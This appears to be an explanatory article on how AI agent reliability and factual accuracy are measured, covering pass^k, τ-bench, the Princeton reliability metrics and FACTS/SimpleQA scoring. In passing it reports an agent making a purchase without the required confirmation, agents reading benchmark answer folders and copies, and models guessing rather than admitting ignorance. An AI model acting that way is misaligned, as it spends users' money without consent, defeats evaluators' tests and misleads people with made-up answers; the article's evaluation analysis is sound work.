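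The records were often wrong in more than one way. Of the failed trials, 78% had an incorrect value in some record, 43% had an unwanted change, and 25% were missing a required change.

The four fifths of failures that ended cleanly after a change would also include cases where the agent opened a support ticket and then explained that it couldn't solve the problem, so agents didn't necessarily tell the customer all was well in all of them. But a company that judged its agent by whether conversations ended normally would still miss most of the failures.

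The researchers sorted the failures into four types. The most common, at 80% on average, was an agent not recovering from an error or an unsuccessful search. In one case, a recently promoted bank employee asked for write access to an internal admin panel. The agent tried to grant it, but the tool returned an error because the employee already had read-only access, and the agent never found a workaround. The 80% figure depends partly on the sorting method, which checks for this type first and assigns it whenever it fits, even if something else also went wrong.

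### Few tasks, few trials

Running more trials doesn't make up for having few tasks. If the tasks are a sample of the requests an agent might receive, the variance of its mean success rate is:

`(variance between tasks + average variance within a task / n) / number of tasks`

The first term measures how much the true success rate varies across tasks, and the second measures how much trials of the same task vary. Increasing n, the number of trials per task, reduces only the second term.

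This is why the means on Thinkingbox-bench are still uncertain after 10,140 trials per model. The 95% confidence interval is 62.8% to 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 62.2% to 68.5% for GPT-5.4, so the data don't settle which model has the higher mean. Opus 5 is clearly more consistent, however. Its pass^20 interval is 43% to 52%, compared with 27% to 35% for GPT-5.4, and the gap is too large to be explained by the difference in formulas.

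The original τ-bench has only 50 airline tasks, so each one is worth two percentage points. A score of 80% in a single run has a margin of error of about 11 points in either direction.

A perfect record on a task is also weak evidence of reliability when the task has been run only a few times. An agent that passes a task three times out of three could still have a true failure rate as high as 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 20 passes out of 20, the rate could be as high as 14%. Opus 5 would probably fail at least once on some of the 241 tasks it always passed if the researchers ran each one another 20 times.

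A high k also magnifies the effect of rare faults unrelated to the model. Li and colleagues count server errors as failed trials. If 1% of trials failed for this reason, an otherwise perfect agent would have a pass^20 of 82%. In one sample, 63 of 9,157 conversations (about 0.7%) had technical errors. It is reasonable to count these errors because customers would experience them too, but they are a poor reason to prefer one model over another.

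The simulated user's behavior also varies between trials, and pass^k can't separate that variation from the agent's own. Thinkingbox limits it by using the same opening message in every trial and running the user, GPT-5.4-mini, at temperature 0.3, while most of the agents run at 1.0. In 5,843 of a sample of 15,000 conversations, the simulated user wrote nothing after the opening message. Any differences between such trials must have come from the agent or the servers.

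In the other conversations, the simulated user followed its instructions less faithfully with some agents than with others. Two judge models looked for replies that contradicted the available information or added something important that it didn't support. They flagged 1.7% of the replies to Claude Opus 5 and 23.9% of the replies to GPT-5.2. When two people checked 60 flagged replies from across the models, each confirmed only about half, so the true rates are probably lower. But the difference between agents is large enough to suggest that some ask questions that lead the simulated user to make things up.

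Scores also depend on which model simulates the customer, so OpenRouter uses gemini-2.5-flash for every agent. It reports that the simulated customer sometimes ends a conversation before the agent has finished, or reveals its hidden instructions. At k = 8 or k = 20, one trial that fails this way is enough to keep a task from counting as consistently solved.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

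Comparing two agents task by task on the same tasks, instead of comparing their averages, removes much of the uncertainty that comes from some tasks being harder than others. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, used this approach to find out what makes agents inconsistent on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. A strong agent based on GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts (pass@10), but only about 36% in all ten (pass^10).

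They ran each task three times under an original set-up and three times under a changed one, then applied two standard tests. For *McNemar's test*, they counted the tasks that the agent solved in all three runs only under the new set-up (gains) and those that it solved in all three only under the old one (losses):

`χ² = (gains − losses)² / (gains + losses)`

If the change made no difference, a result above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time. With 30 gains and 10 losses, the result is 10, which is strong evidence of an improvement. With 110 gains and 90 losses, the net gain is still 20, but the result is only 2, which could easily be chance.

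McNemar's test does not count an agent's improvement from one success to two in three trials of a task. The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* can detect such an improvement. For each task, the tester subtracts the old number of successes from the new one, then ranks the non-zero differences by size and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. If the change made no difference, this sum should be about half the total of all the ranks.

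Kimi 2.5's results show why it helps to use both tests. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the task instructions to make the conditions for success explicit, Kimi had a net gain of only nine tasks, too few for McNemar's test to rule out chance. The Wilcoxon test did find an improvement, averaging 0.14 extra successes per task, so Kimi was succeeding more often but not yet every time.

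The same rewriting helped GPT-5 much more, raising its pass^3 from 45% to 58%, a net gain of 48 tasks. Some of its inconsistency had apparently come from interpreting unclear instructions differently from run to run. However, the researchers based the new wording on the grading scripts, so part of the improvement may come from telling the agent what the grader would check.

Setting the temperature to 0 and using server routines that give the same result whatever the batch size removed randomness from the model, with mixed effects. Two small models, OpenCUA and UI-TARS-1.5, had net gains of 20 and 19 tasks, while a small Qwen model had a net loss of 20. None became fully consistent. Qwen's mean under these conditions was 29%, but its pass^3 was 17%. The remaining variation presumably came from the desktop, where a window may open a moment later in one run than in another.

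Cosmetic changes to the desktop can reduce consistency. When two of the three runs used a desktop that looked different but worked the same way, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a net loss of 20 tasks, and its pass^3 fell from 61% to 56%. GPT-5 had a net loss of 10, which was not statistically significant.

A company choosing between two service agents could use the same tests, counting the tasks that only one of the agents solves every time. Both tests assume that the tasks are independent, which isn't always true. The telecom tasks in τ²-bench, for example, reuse the same small faults in different combinations. An agent that can't fix one of those faults will fail every task that contains it, and the tests will count this one weakness as many separate pieces of evidence.

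## Is succeeding every time the same as being reliable?

pass^k shows whether an agent repeats a success when the task stays the same, but reliability involves more than that. An agent could handle Dana's refund twenty times in a row and then fail when she writes "want my money back for the kettle pls". It could also get customers what they want in a way that nobody authorized. In early 2025, a *Washington Post* columnist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it spent $31.43 on a delivery without asking, although OpenAI's safeguards required the user's confirmation before any purchase.

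Rabanser and colleagues, who recount the egg purchase, divide reliability into four dimensions. *Consistency* means behaving the same way under the same conditions. *Robustness* is the ability to cope with changed conditions, and *predictability* is the agent's ability to recognize when it is likely to fail. *Safety*, in this framework, means limiting the damage from failures. The Princeton group published the framework in February 2026 and revised it in June for ICML, a machine-learning conference. They took the dimensions from safety engineering for aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and railways, where regulators treat the severity of failures separately from their frequency.

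Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. pass^k is close to this, but it counts trials instead of hours. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the definition doesn't yet suit agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, which requests an agent will receive or what conditions it must work in. They offer twelve metrics as a working substitute, each scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores better. In *New Paper*, an essay about the work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the choice of metrics is partly subjective. They fixed the list before running any experiments so that the results couldn't influence it.

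### Fifteen models and two kinds of work

The June version covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model attempted the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that remained after the researchers excluded those with known errors. Each also attempted 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. These questions are simple for people, who typically get more than 90% right, but they require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. The easiest take one or two steps and the hardest six or more. The grader accepts only answers that match the key, apart from formatting.

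The researchers ran every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model supported it. They also tested five rewordings of each task, changed the format of the data, and made tool calls fail at random with a probability of 0.2. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, and they used GPT-4o as a judge to check the transcripts for broken rules.

The group publishes its results online in the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that tests agents. On November 25, 2026, the tracker still listed the same 15 agents. The newest were based on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the results are about half a year behind the leading models.

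The tracker also reports that in the earlier GAIA runs, agents could open a folder that contained the correct answers, and many went straight to websites that host copies of the benchmark. An agent that looks up the answer every time appears both accurate and consistent. Princeton has since removed the answers from the folder and blocked the common sites.

### Full marks for failing every time

To calculate *outcome consistency*, the tester finds the share of trials, p, that the agent passes on each task, applies this formula and averages over tasks:

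`outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²`

A task scores 1 if every trial ends the same way and 0 if the agent passes exactly half of them. The formula treats passes and failures symmetrically, so four passes out of five give 0.36, and so does one pass out of five. An agent that fails every trial of every task therefore gets a perfect score.

Outcome consistency is informative only alongside accuracy, because agents with very different accuracy can be equally consistent. In the GAIA table on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page, the least accurate agent answers 12.9% of questions correctly and the most accurate answers 79.2%, yet both have an outcome consistency of 0.84, the highest of any agent. Rabanser and colleagues also found that some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder questions, probably because they kept failing them.

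It also flatters agents when there are few trials. If C is an agent's true outcome consistency and K is the number of trials per task, then:

`average measured score = C + (1 − C) / K`

An agent with a 50% chance of passing each task has a true score of 0, but it scores an average of 0.20 with five trials and 0.33 with three. With one trial, every agent scores 1. Testers can remove this bias by calculating (K × score − 1) / (K − 1), where K is the number of trials. Without this correction, scores from tests with different numbers of trials aren't comparable.

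The February formula had a worse fault, which was that it gave every task with mixed results a score of 0. It divided the variance of a task's results by the largest variance possible at that success rate, but its estimate of the variance was always slightly too large for this purpose. The ratio exceeded 1 whenever the results were mixed, which made the score negative, and the software raised it to 0. Four readers independently pointed this out. Airline figures from March 2026 on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page predate the correction. They include the 0.69 mentioned earlier for an agent that usually failed, which means only that 18 of the 26 tasks ended the same way every time.

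The consistency dimension has three other metrics. *Distributional trajectory consistency* measures how similar the mix of actions is from run to run, and *sequential trajectory consistency* measures how similar their order is. *Resource consistency* measures how much the time, money and computing used vary between runs of the same task.

Rabanser and colleagues found that agents choose similar actions from run to run but vary the order, which they call a "what but not when" pattern. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for the mix of actions and 0.53 for their order. Some of this gap is built into the metrics, because two runs with the same actions in the same order score 1 on both, while reordering the actions lowers only the second score. But the order can matter in service work. If an agent charges a card before checking the stock and is interrupted between the two steps, the customer may have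 paid for an unavailable item, even if the agent usually completes the purchase correctly.

### Rewording and broken tools

*Prompt robustness* compares accuracy on reworded tasks with accuracy on the originals:

`prompt robustness = min(reworded accuracy / original accuracy, 1)`

An agent whose accuracy falls from 60% to 48% when tasks are reworded gets a prompt robustness score of 0.8. Because the formula compares averages, it can miss large changes on individual tasks. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it had passed and pass ten it had failed, it still scores 1. A weak agent also has less accuracy to lose. Claude 3 Haiku has a perfect prompt robustness score on the airline tasks, according to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page, but it passes only 20.5% of trials.

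GPT-4o wrote the rewordings in the style of hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and missing words. One GAIA-style example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewording begins "hey so the eiffel tower is in france right?" and then asks about Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out the country or its capital. The researchers cleaned up formatting and discarded very short outputs, but this would not catch a rewording that made a task easier or changed its meaning.

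Even so, prompt robustness varied more between models than the other two robustness metrics did, ranging from 0.66 to 1.00 on GAIA. The agent with the highest overall reliability there scored 0.77, meaning its accuracy fell from 68.5% to about 53% when the wording changed. Rewording had less effect on most recent models in the airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a reworded airline request still leads to one of a few valid tool calls, whereas a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead the agent to run a different search.

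*Fault robustness* is the same comparison when tool calls fail, and *environment robustness* is the same comparison when data arrives in a different format, such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". Most models scored close to 1 on both. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical failures but have trouble with changes in wording.

The design of the fault test may explain part of this. In the published pseudocode, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error. The retries succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so all three fail only 10.5% of the time. A fault starts in 20% of calls, but only about 2% of calls return an error to the agent. In a task with ten tool calls, the agent would have about a one in five chance of seeing any error. If the software works as the pseudocode describes, the high scores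 are weak evidence that agents can recover from faults themselves.

### Can the agent tell when it has failed?

If an agent knew which refunds it had probably got wrong, a shop could send those to a member of staff. To test this, the researchers asked each agent for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 after every task. *Calibration* is how closely these ratings match the agent's success rate. The tester sorts the trials into ten bands by confidence and compares the two within each band:

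`calibration = 1 − Σ (share of trials in band × |success rate − mean confidence|)`

If an agent always reports 90% confidence and succeeds 55% of the time, the gap is 0.35 and its calibration is 0.65.

*Discrimination* is whether the agent gives higher ratings to its successes than to its failures. The tester takes every possible pair of one success and one failure, and counts the pairs in which the success has the higher rating:

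`discrimination = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs`

A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its discrimination score is 0.5, so no one can use its confidence ratings to choose which refunds to check.

Calibration has clearly improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination has improved from a very low level on the airline tasks but has not improved on GAIA, where the most accurate agent scores only 0.57. Rabanser and colleagues also tested whether accuracy rose when they kept only the trials in which the agent was most confident. On the airline tasks, most models did no better than if the trials had been chosen at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest benefit.

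The third predictability metric, the *Brier score*, combines both qualities. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. The score isn't entirely independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues present their metrics that way. An agent that always claims to be certain gets a score equal to its accuracy.

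GPT-5.5 passed 79.5% of airline trials and had a Brier score of 0.844, where higher is better, according to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page. A score this high can mean little, because the model would have scored 0.837 by reporting 79.5% confidence every time.

The timing of the question also limits its use. The researchers asked for the rating after the task was over, when the agent might already have issued the refund, but a shop would need a warning before the refund was issued.

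### Wrong charges and refunds

The two safety metrics separate how often an agent breaks a rule from how much harm the violation could do. *Compliance* is the share of trials without any violation. For the *harm severity* score, the judge model rates each violation, and the tester takes the worst one in each trial that has any:

`harm severity = 1 − average weight of the worst violation`

The weights are 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Despite the name, a higher score means less harm. The average includes only trials with violations, because many harmless conversations would otherwise hide a few serious failures.

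On the airline tasks, the judge looked for changes the customer hadn't authorized, incorrect amounts of money, missing identity checks, and agents giving in to pressure to bend the policy. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models.

Newer models break the rules much less often. The published compliance scores correspond to violations in 50 of 78 airline trials for Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, and in 5 of 78 for GPT-5.5, from April 2026. The two models' harm severity scores are much closer, at 0.30 and 0.40. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but GPT-5.5's score of 0.40 means an average severity weight of 0.6, which is above medium, so the judge must have rated a violation high in at least one of those five trials.

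### Has reliability fallen behind accuracy?

The paper's main finding is that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability (an average that leaves out safety) rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs.

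How much this matters to a shop depends on which kind of consistency it wants. The airline scores for three models can be broken down further. They fit three trials per task, although the paper describes five. With 26 tasks, for example, GPT-5.5's 79.5% accuracy matches 62 passes in 78 trials, but no whole number of passes in 130. With three trials, a task's consistency score is 1 if all the results agree and 1/9 if they don't, so the average gives the number of tasks with mixed results. The accuracy then narrows down how many tasks the agent always passed. The figures for GPT-5.2 come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page.

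| Model | Trials passed | Outcome consistency | Tasks always passed | Tasks always failed | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 1 to 3 | 16 to 18 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 12 or 13 | 7 or 8 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 18 or 19 | 2 or 3 | 5 |

Outcome consistency barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, because the number of tasks with mixed results fell only from six to five. But GPT-5.5 passed at least five more of the 26 tasks on every run than GPT-5.2 did, so pass^3 rose by 19 to 27 percentage points, at least as much as accuracy. Most of the increase in always-passed tasks came from a drop in always-failed tasks, which does not raise outcome consistency.

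On these tasks, the share of requests that a shop could safely leave to the agent grew about as fast as accuracy, or faster, while the number of requests with unpredictable results hardly changed. Rabanser and colleagues emphasize the second finding. One pair of models on 26 tasks can't establish a general trend, and on GAIA the group found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable overall than the models they replaced.

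Reliability could still be improving quickly, even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy. In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues point out that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they don't believe this will happen. They expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

### One agent, two reliability profiles

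An agent that looks dependable at an airline's help desk may not be dependable at research. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard reports these results for GPT-5.5:

| | GAIA | τ-bench airline |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.8% | 79.5% |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Predictability | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Safety | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Overall reliability | 0.79 | 0.89 |

GPT-5.5 ranks second of the 15 agents for reliability on the airline tasks and eighth on GAIA. Almost all of the difference is in consistency. On the airline tasks, the database is the same at the start of every trial, and the agent has a short list of tools. On GAIA, it can search the web in many different ways, and the pages it finds may change between runs, so some of the inconsistency may come from the web.

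GAIA is the harder test on some dimensions, but agents were better calibrated on it than on the airline tasks, where all of them were overconfident. The safety scores are hard to compare because the judge checked different rules for each benchmark. GAIA agents mostly look things up, so they have few chances to make errors like overcharging a customer.

The GAIA ranking is also a poor guide for a buyer. The agent in fifth place, three places above GPT-5.5, answers only 25.7% of the questions correctly. It ranks fifth because of its outcome consistency of 0.82, which comes mostly from failing the same questions repeatedly.

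### Would a good enough agent make all this unnecessary?

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that reliability will improve on its own as agents become more capable. They accept that an agent that never fails is consistent and is right to be certain every time. But they reply that current agents are far from perfect, and that two agents with similar accuracy can differ in how predictably they fail, as GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 did on Thinkingbox-bench.

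The objection is stronger for outcome consistency than for prompt robustness or harm severity. At 80% accuracy, outcome consistency can be as low as 0.36, but at 99% it can't fall below 0.96, so it has little room to vary. High accuracy on the original tasks puts no such limit on the other two metrics. An agent that gets 99% of refunds right could still make more errors when requests contain typos, or send $4,000 instead of $40 in the remaining 1%.

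Rabanser and colleagues also argue that agents will stay far from perfect because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. That is a good reason to keep measuring reliability in research, but it doesn't help a shop decide about its own agent. Refunds like Dana's don't get harder when a new benchmark comes out, so an agent could become nearly perfect at them while failing half of the latest test.

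The essay suggests that autonomous, high-stakes work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stop mattering, or 1,000 to 10 failures per million conversations. Neither benchmark could show that an agent had reached this level. To be 95% confident that the success rate is at least 99.9%, a tester would need about 3,000 trials without a failure, and for 99.999% about 300,000. Even five runs of the 26 airline tasks give only 130 trials.

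### Is consistency always a good thing?

The other objection is that some users want variety. A brainstorming tool that offers the same ideas every time is consistent but useless. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can weight each dimension to suit their purpose, or leave it out.

Outcome consistency records only whether each trial succeeds, so a writing assistant that produced a different good story every time would get full marks. Trajectory consistency is the metric that conflicts with variety, because it penalizes an agent for reaching good results by different routes. According to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Methodology* page, this metric compares only successful runs, so an agent loses points on it only by varying how it succeeds.

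Variation of this kind can be a fault or a strength in a service agent. If Dana's order doesn't appear under her email address, the agent should try her name and zip code, even though other trials didn't need that step. But the shop has reason to object if the agent sometimes issues the refund before she agrees to it. Trajectory consistency can't distinguish these cases because it compares the runs only with each other, not with the shop's policy.

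## How is factual accuracy tested from memory, from documents and with web search?

τ-bench and Thinkingbox-bench mostly grade what an agent does. Three of the four tests in Google DeepMind's FACTS suite grade what a model writes, whether from memory, after a web search or about a supplied document. The main score in each is *accuracy*, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. A model that admits it doesn't know gets the same zero as one that makes something up, although Dana would much prefer the admission.

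### From memory: 2,104 short questions

FACTS Parametric tests whether a model can answer short factual questions without tools. One question is "who played harmonica on the rockford files theme song" (Tommy Morgan). Another is about the boiling point of the chemical triphosgene, and any answer from 203 to 206 °C counts as correct.

Cheng and colleagues started from questions that reflected the interests of many users, then picked the least common topics among them. Gemini 2.5 Pro looked up an answer to each question on the web, and the researchers kept the question only if a Wikipedia page supported that answer. They chose Wikipedia because most models have probably trained on it, so a model that answers wrongly is more likely to have failed to recall the fact than to have never seen it.

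Next, they put the questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and kept only those that all five got wrong. Three people then checked every remaining question and answer, and the researchers corrected or discarded the faulty ones. Half of the final 2,104 questions are public, and Kaggle keeps the other half private so that developers can't tune their models to them.

Gemini 2.5 Pro grades each reply against the answer key three times, and the score averages the three grades. It can grade a reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, or as "unknown" if it can't determine whether the reply matches the key. All of these grades except "unknown" come from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 questions that OpenAI introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024).

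### With web search: three boxers and one sum

FACTS Search has 1,884 questions that usually take more than one search to answer. Every model uses the same search engine, Brave, with the same description of how to call it, so no model scores higher because its developer has a better search engine.

| Subset | Questions | Origin | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Tail | 328 | People wrote questions that a single search wouldn't answer | Number of solo albums by 2017's most-followed Instagram user before reaching that position (two) |
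| Wiki Two-Hop | 932 | Software replaced the subject of a Wikipedia question with an indirect description | Month in 2017 when European regulators gave orphan-drug status to DrugBank entry DB11978 (October) |
| Wiki Multi-Doc | 268 | Gemini wrote questions that draw on several Wikipedia pages | Sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers (5821) |
| KG Hops | 356 | Software chained together facts from Google's Knowledge Graph, a large database | Earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos* (*Grave of the Vampire*) |

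The boxing question describes the three men without naming them: the British boxer who beat Vazik Kazarian at the 1960 Olympics, the Moroccan who competed in the light welterweight event at the same Games, and a Dane who boxed at both the 1960 and 1964 Olympics. A model might start by searching for Kazarian, which should lead to the light welterweight results and so to the British and Moroccan boxers. It then has to compare Denmark's teams at the two Games to identify the Dane, find all three birth years and add them up.

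The grader, Gemini 2.0 Flash, checks only whether the final answer matches the answer key. So a model fails if it finds all three boxers but gets one birth year wrong by a year, and passes if it picks a wrong boxer who was born in the same year as the right one. A lucky guess is unlikely on this question, but a model guessing the month in the drug question would be right about one time in twelve. Guessing correctly is much harder in DeepSearchQA, a separate set of 900 search tasks described on Google DeepMind's *Evals* page, because the model must give a complete list of answers.

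More searching didn't necessarily mean better answers. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, 83.8%, with an average of 3.4 searches per question. Grok 4 Fast searched the most, 4.7 times on average, and got 67.3% right.

### From a document: one unsupported claim

In FACTS Grounding, the model gets a document of up to 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words) and a request that calls for a long answer, such as a summary. The documents come from fields including finance, medicine and law.

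In one example, a user asks how robots that wash skyscraper windows work and what they mean for the people who do the job now. The document describes one such robot. A model that explained the robot perfectly would still fail if it added a true remark about window washers' pay that wasn't in the document.

Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, each check whether the document supports every claim that needs support, and the score is the average of their verdicts. Cheng and colleagues used judges from two companies because models tend to favor their own output. The same judges also disqualify evasive answers, such as a reply that revenue fell because the company "faced challenges".

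The all-or-nothing rule penalizes long answers more than short ones. If each claim has a 99% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with 20 claims passes 82% of the time and one with 40 claims passes 67% of the time. A model can therefore raise its score by writing less, as long as the judges still accept that it has addressed the request.

The request writers made sure that every request could be answered from the documents. This makes grading simpler, but the test doesn't measure whether a model notices when a document lacks the answer. A help-desk agent often needs to notice this, because customers ask about things the policy doesn't cover.

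### Questions chosen because models failed them

On FACTS Parametric, OpenAI's o3 model answered about 41% of the questions incorrectly. The benchmark excludes every question that any of five open-weight models could answer, so this figure doesn't measure o3's error rate on ordinary questions. Suppose users ask 1,000 questions and all five models fail 50 of them. Another model that correctly answers 60% of those 50 and 99% of the rest would have an error rate of 40% on a test made from the 50, but only about 3% on all 1,000.

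*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a revision of OpenAI's test by researchers at Google, shows how much this kind of selection can change a score. The researchers found wrong answers in the original key and many near-duplicate questions, including 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They cut the 4,326 questions to 1,000, partly by removing duplicates, ambiguous questions and questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their content.

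Correcting the answer key and removing ambiguous questions made the test easier, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 54.0 to 58.4. The researchers then made the test harder again by removing 73 questions that leading models all answered correctly, and the same model's score fell to 55.6.

The models used to filter questions can also affect the ranking. Haas and colleagues identified hard questions by testing GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the new test than on the original SimpleQA, and two later Claude models scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower. Related models may have similar gaps in their knowledge, so if one fails a question, the others are more likely to fail it too. But later Gemini models showed no significant drop, so this can't be the whole explanation.

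Cheng and colleagues used open-weight models to filter the Parametric questions so that no ranked model would influence the selection. They were less careful with Search, where the last filter removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also on the leaderboard, and the other models there may still be able to answer some of the remaining questions from memory.

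Filtered questions soon become easier for newer models. Google DeepMind reported that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Haas and colleagues found that even the older models scored nearly perfectly when allowed to use tools, so a low score without tools doesn't mean that an agent that can search will answer incorrectly.

### When a model declines to answer

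Besides accuracy, Cheng and colleagues report three other metrics for Parametric and Search. The *hedging rate* is the share of questions that the model declines to answer, and *attempted accuracy* is the share of correct answers among the questions it did answer. *F1* combines accuracy and attempted accuracy in a type of average, the harmonic mean, that stays closer to the lower of the two:

`F1 = 2 × accuracy × attempted accuracy / (accuracy + attempted accuracy)`

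The choice of metric decides which of these two models comes out ahead on Parametric:

| | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.0% | 55.7% |
| Hedging rate | 1.9% | 13.3% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | about 41% | about 31% |
| Attempted accuracy | 58.2% | 64.3% |
| F1 | 57.6 | 59.7 |

Out of 2,104 questions, o3 gave about 27 more correct answers than GPT-5 and about 210 more wrong ones. Accuracy scores reflect only the difference in correct answers. If GPT-5 had guessed on the roughly 280 questions it declined, it could have matched o3's accuracy by getting about one in ten of them right.

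In Search, Grok 4 was slightly more accurate than Claude 4.5 Opus (75.3% versus 73.2%), but it gave wrong answers to about 19% of the questions, compared with 10% for Claude. Newer models have since overtaken all of these. In March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led both tests, with 79% on Parametric and 86% on Search, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

Attempted accuracy has the opposite weakness to accuracy. A model that answers the one question it is sure of and declines the other 2,103 gets 100%. F1 is a compromise, but it still rewards some guessing, which is easier to see in an equivalent form:

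`F1 = 2 × correct answers / (all questions + attempted questions)`

Each extra attempt adds 1 to the denominator of F1 and, if the answer is right, 2 to the numerator. On a long test, guessing therefore raises F1 whenever the chance of being right is more than half the model's current F1. This threshold is lower for weaker models. It is about 30% for GPT-5 but about 11% for o4-mini, which has an F1 of 21.6.

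"Hedging" in these metrics means not giving an answer. Under the SimpleQA Verified rules, a model that writes "it may be" followed by a wrong name is marked incorrect, while one that lists several candidates without choosing is marked as not having attempted the question. Cautious wording is a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers expressed no doubt. Of the answers that did express doubt, 64% were wrong, compared with 40% of those that did not.

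### Should a wrong answer cost points?

Scoring by accuracy alone rewards guessing because a guess can gain a point but can't lose one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so on a test scored by accuracy alone, guessing scores higher on average than answering "I don't know".

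Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that models still make things up partly because benchmarks reward guessing. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks the team examined gave no credit for declining to answer. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess can still earn points when a search finds nothing.

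They propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is p, then:

`expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)`

The expected score from answering is positive only when p, the probability that the answer is correct, is greater than the threshold t, so a model that can accurately estimate p scores best by following the instruction. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%.

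Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the idea with four leading models on the original SimpleQA. They added a simple safeguard, in which the model answered each question twice and declined if the answers disagreed. This reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer aiming for the highest accuracy would leave it out. When the prompt stated a penalty, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

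The main objection is that no single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, pointing out that making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up an elevator's capacity. Results for two models on SimpleQA Verified show that the penalty can determine which model ranks higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered nearly every question, getting 55.3% of all questions right and 43.6% wrong. Claude Opus 4 declined to answer almost two thirds of the questions, and got 19.2% of all questions right and 16.3% wrong. If a right answer earns one point, Claude scores higher than Gemini only when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.3 points.

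A company could set the penalty for wrong answers by working out what they cost it, but the maintainers of a public leaderboard have to choose one penalty for everyone or, as Kalai and colleagues suggest, report results at several.

### A benchmark with a fixed penalty

AA-Omniscience, which the testing company Artificial Analysis released in November 2025, subtracts a full point for each wrong answer. It asks 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, without tools, and tells the model that declining is better than being wrong. The main score runs from −100 to 100:

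`net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions`

Answers that are right but not precise enough count as partially correct. Like declined questions, they neither gain nor lose points. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8, with 36% accuracy. GPT-5's net score works out at about −10 because it answered roughly half of all questions incorrectly.

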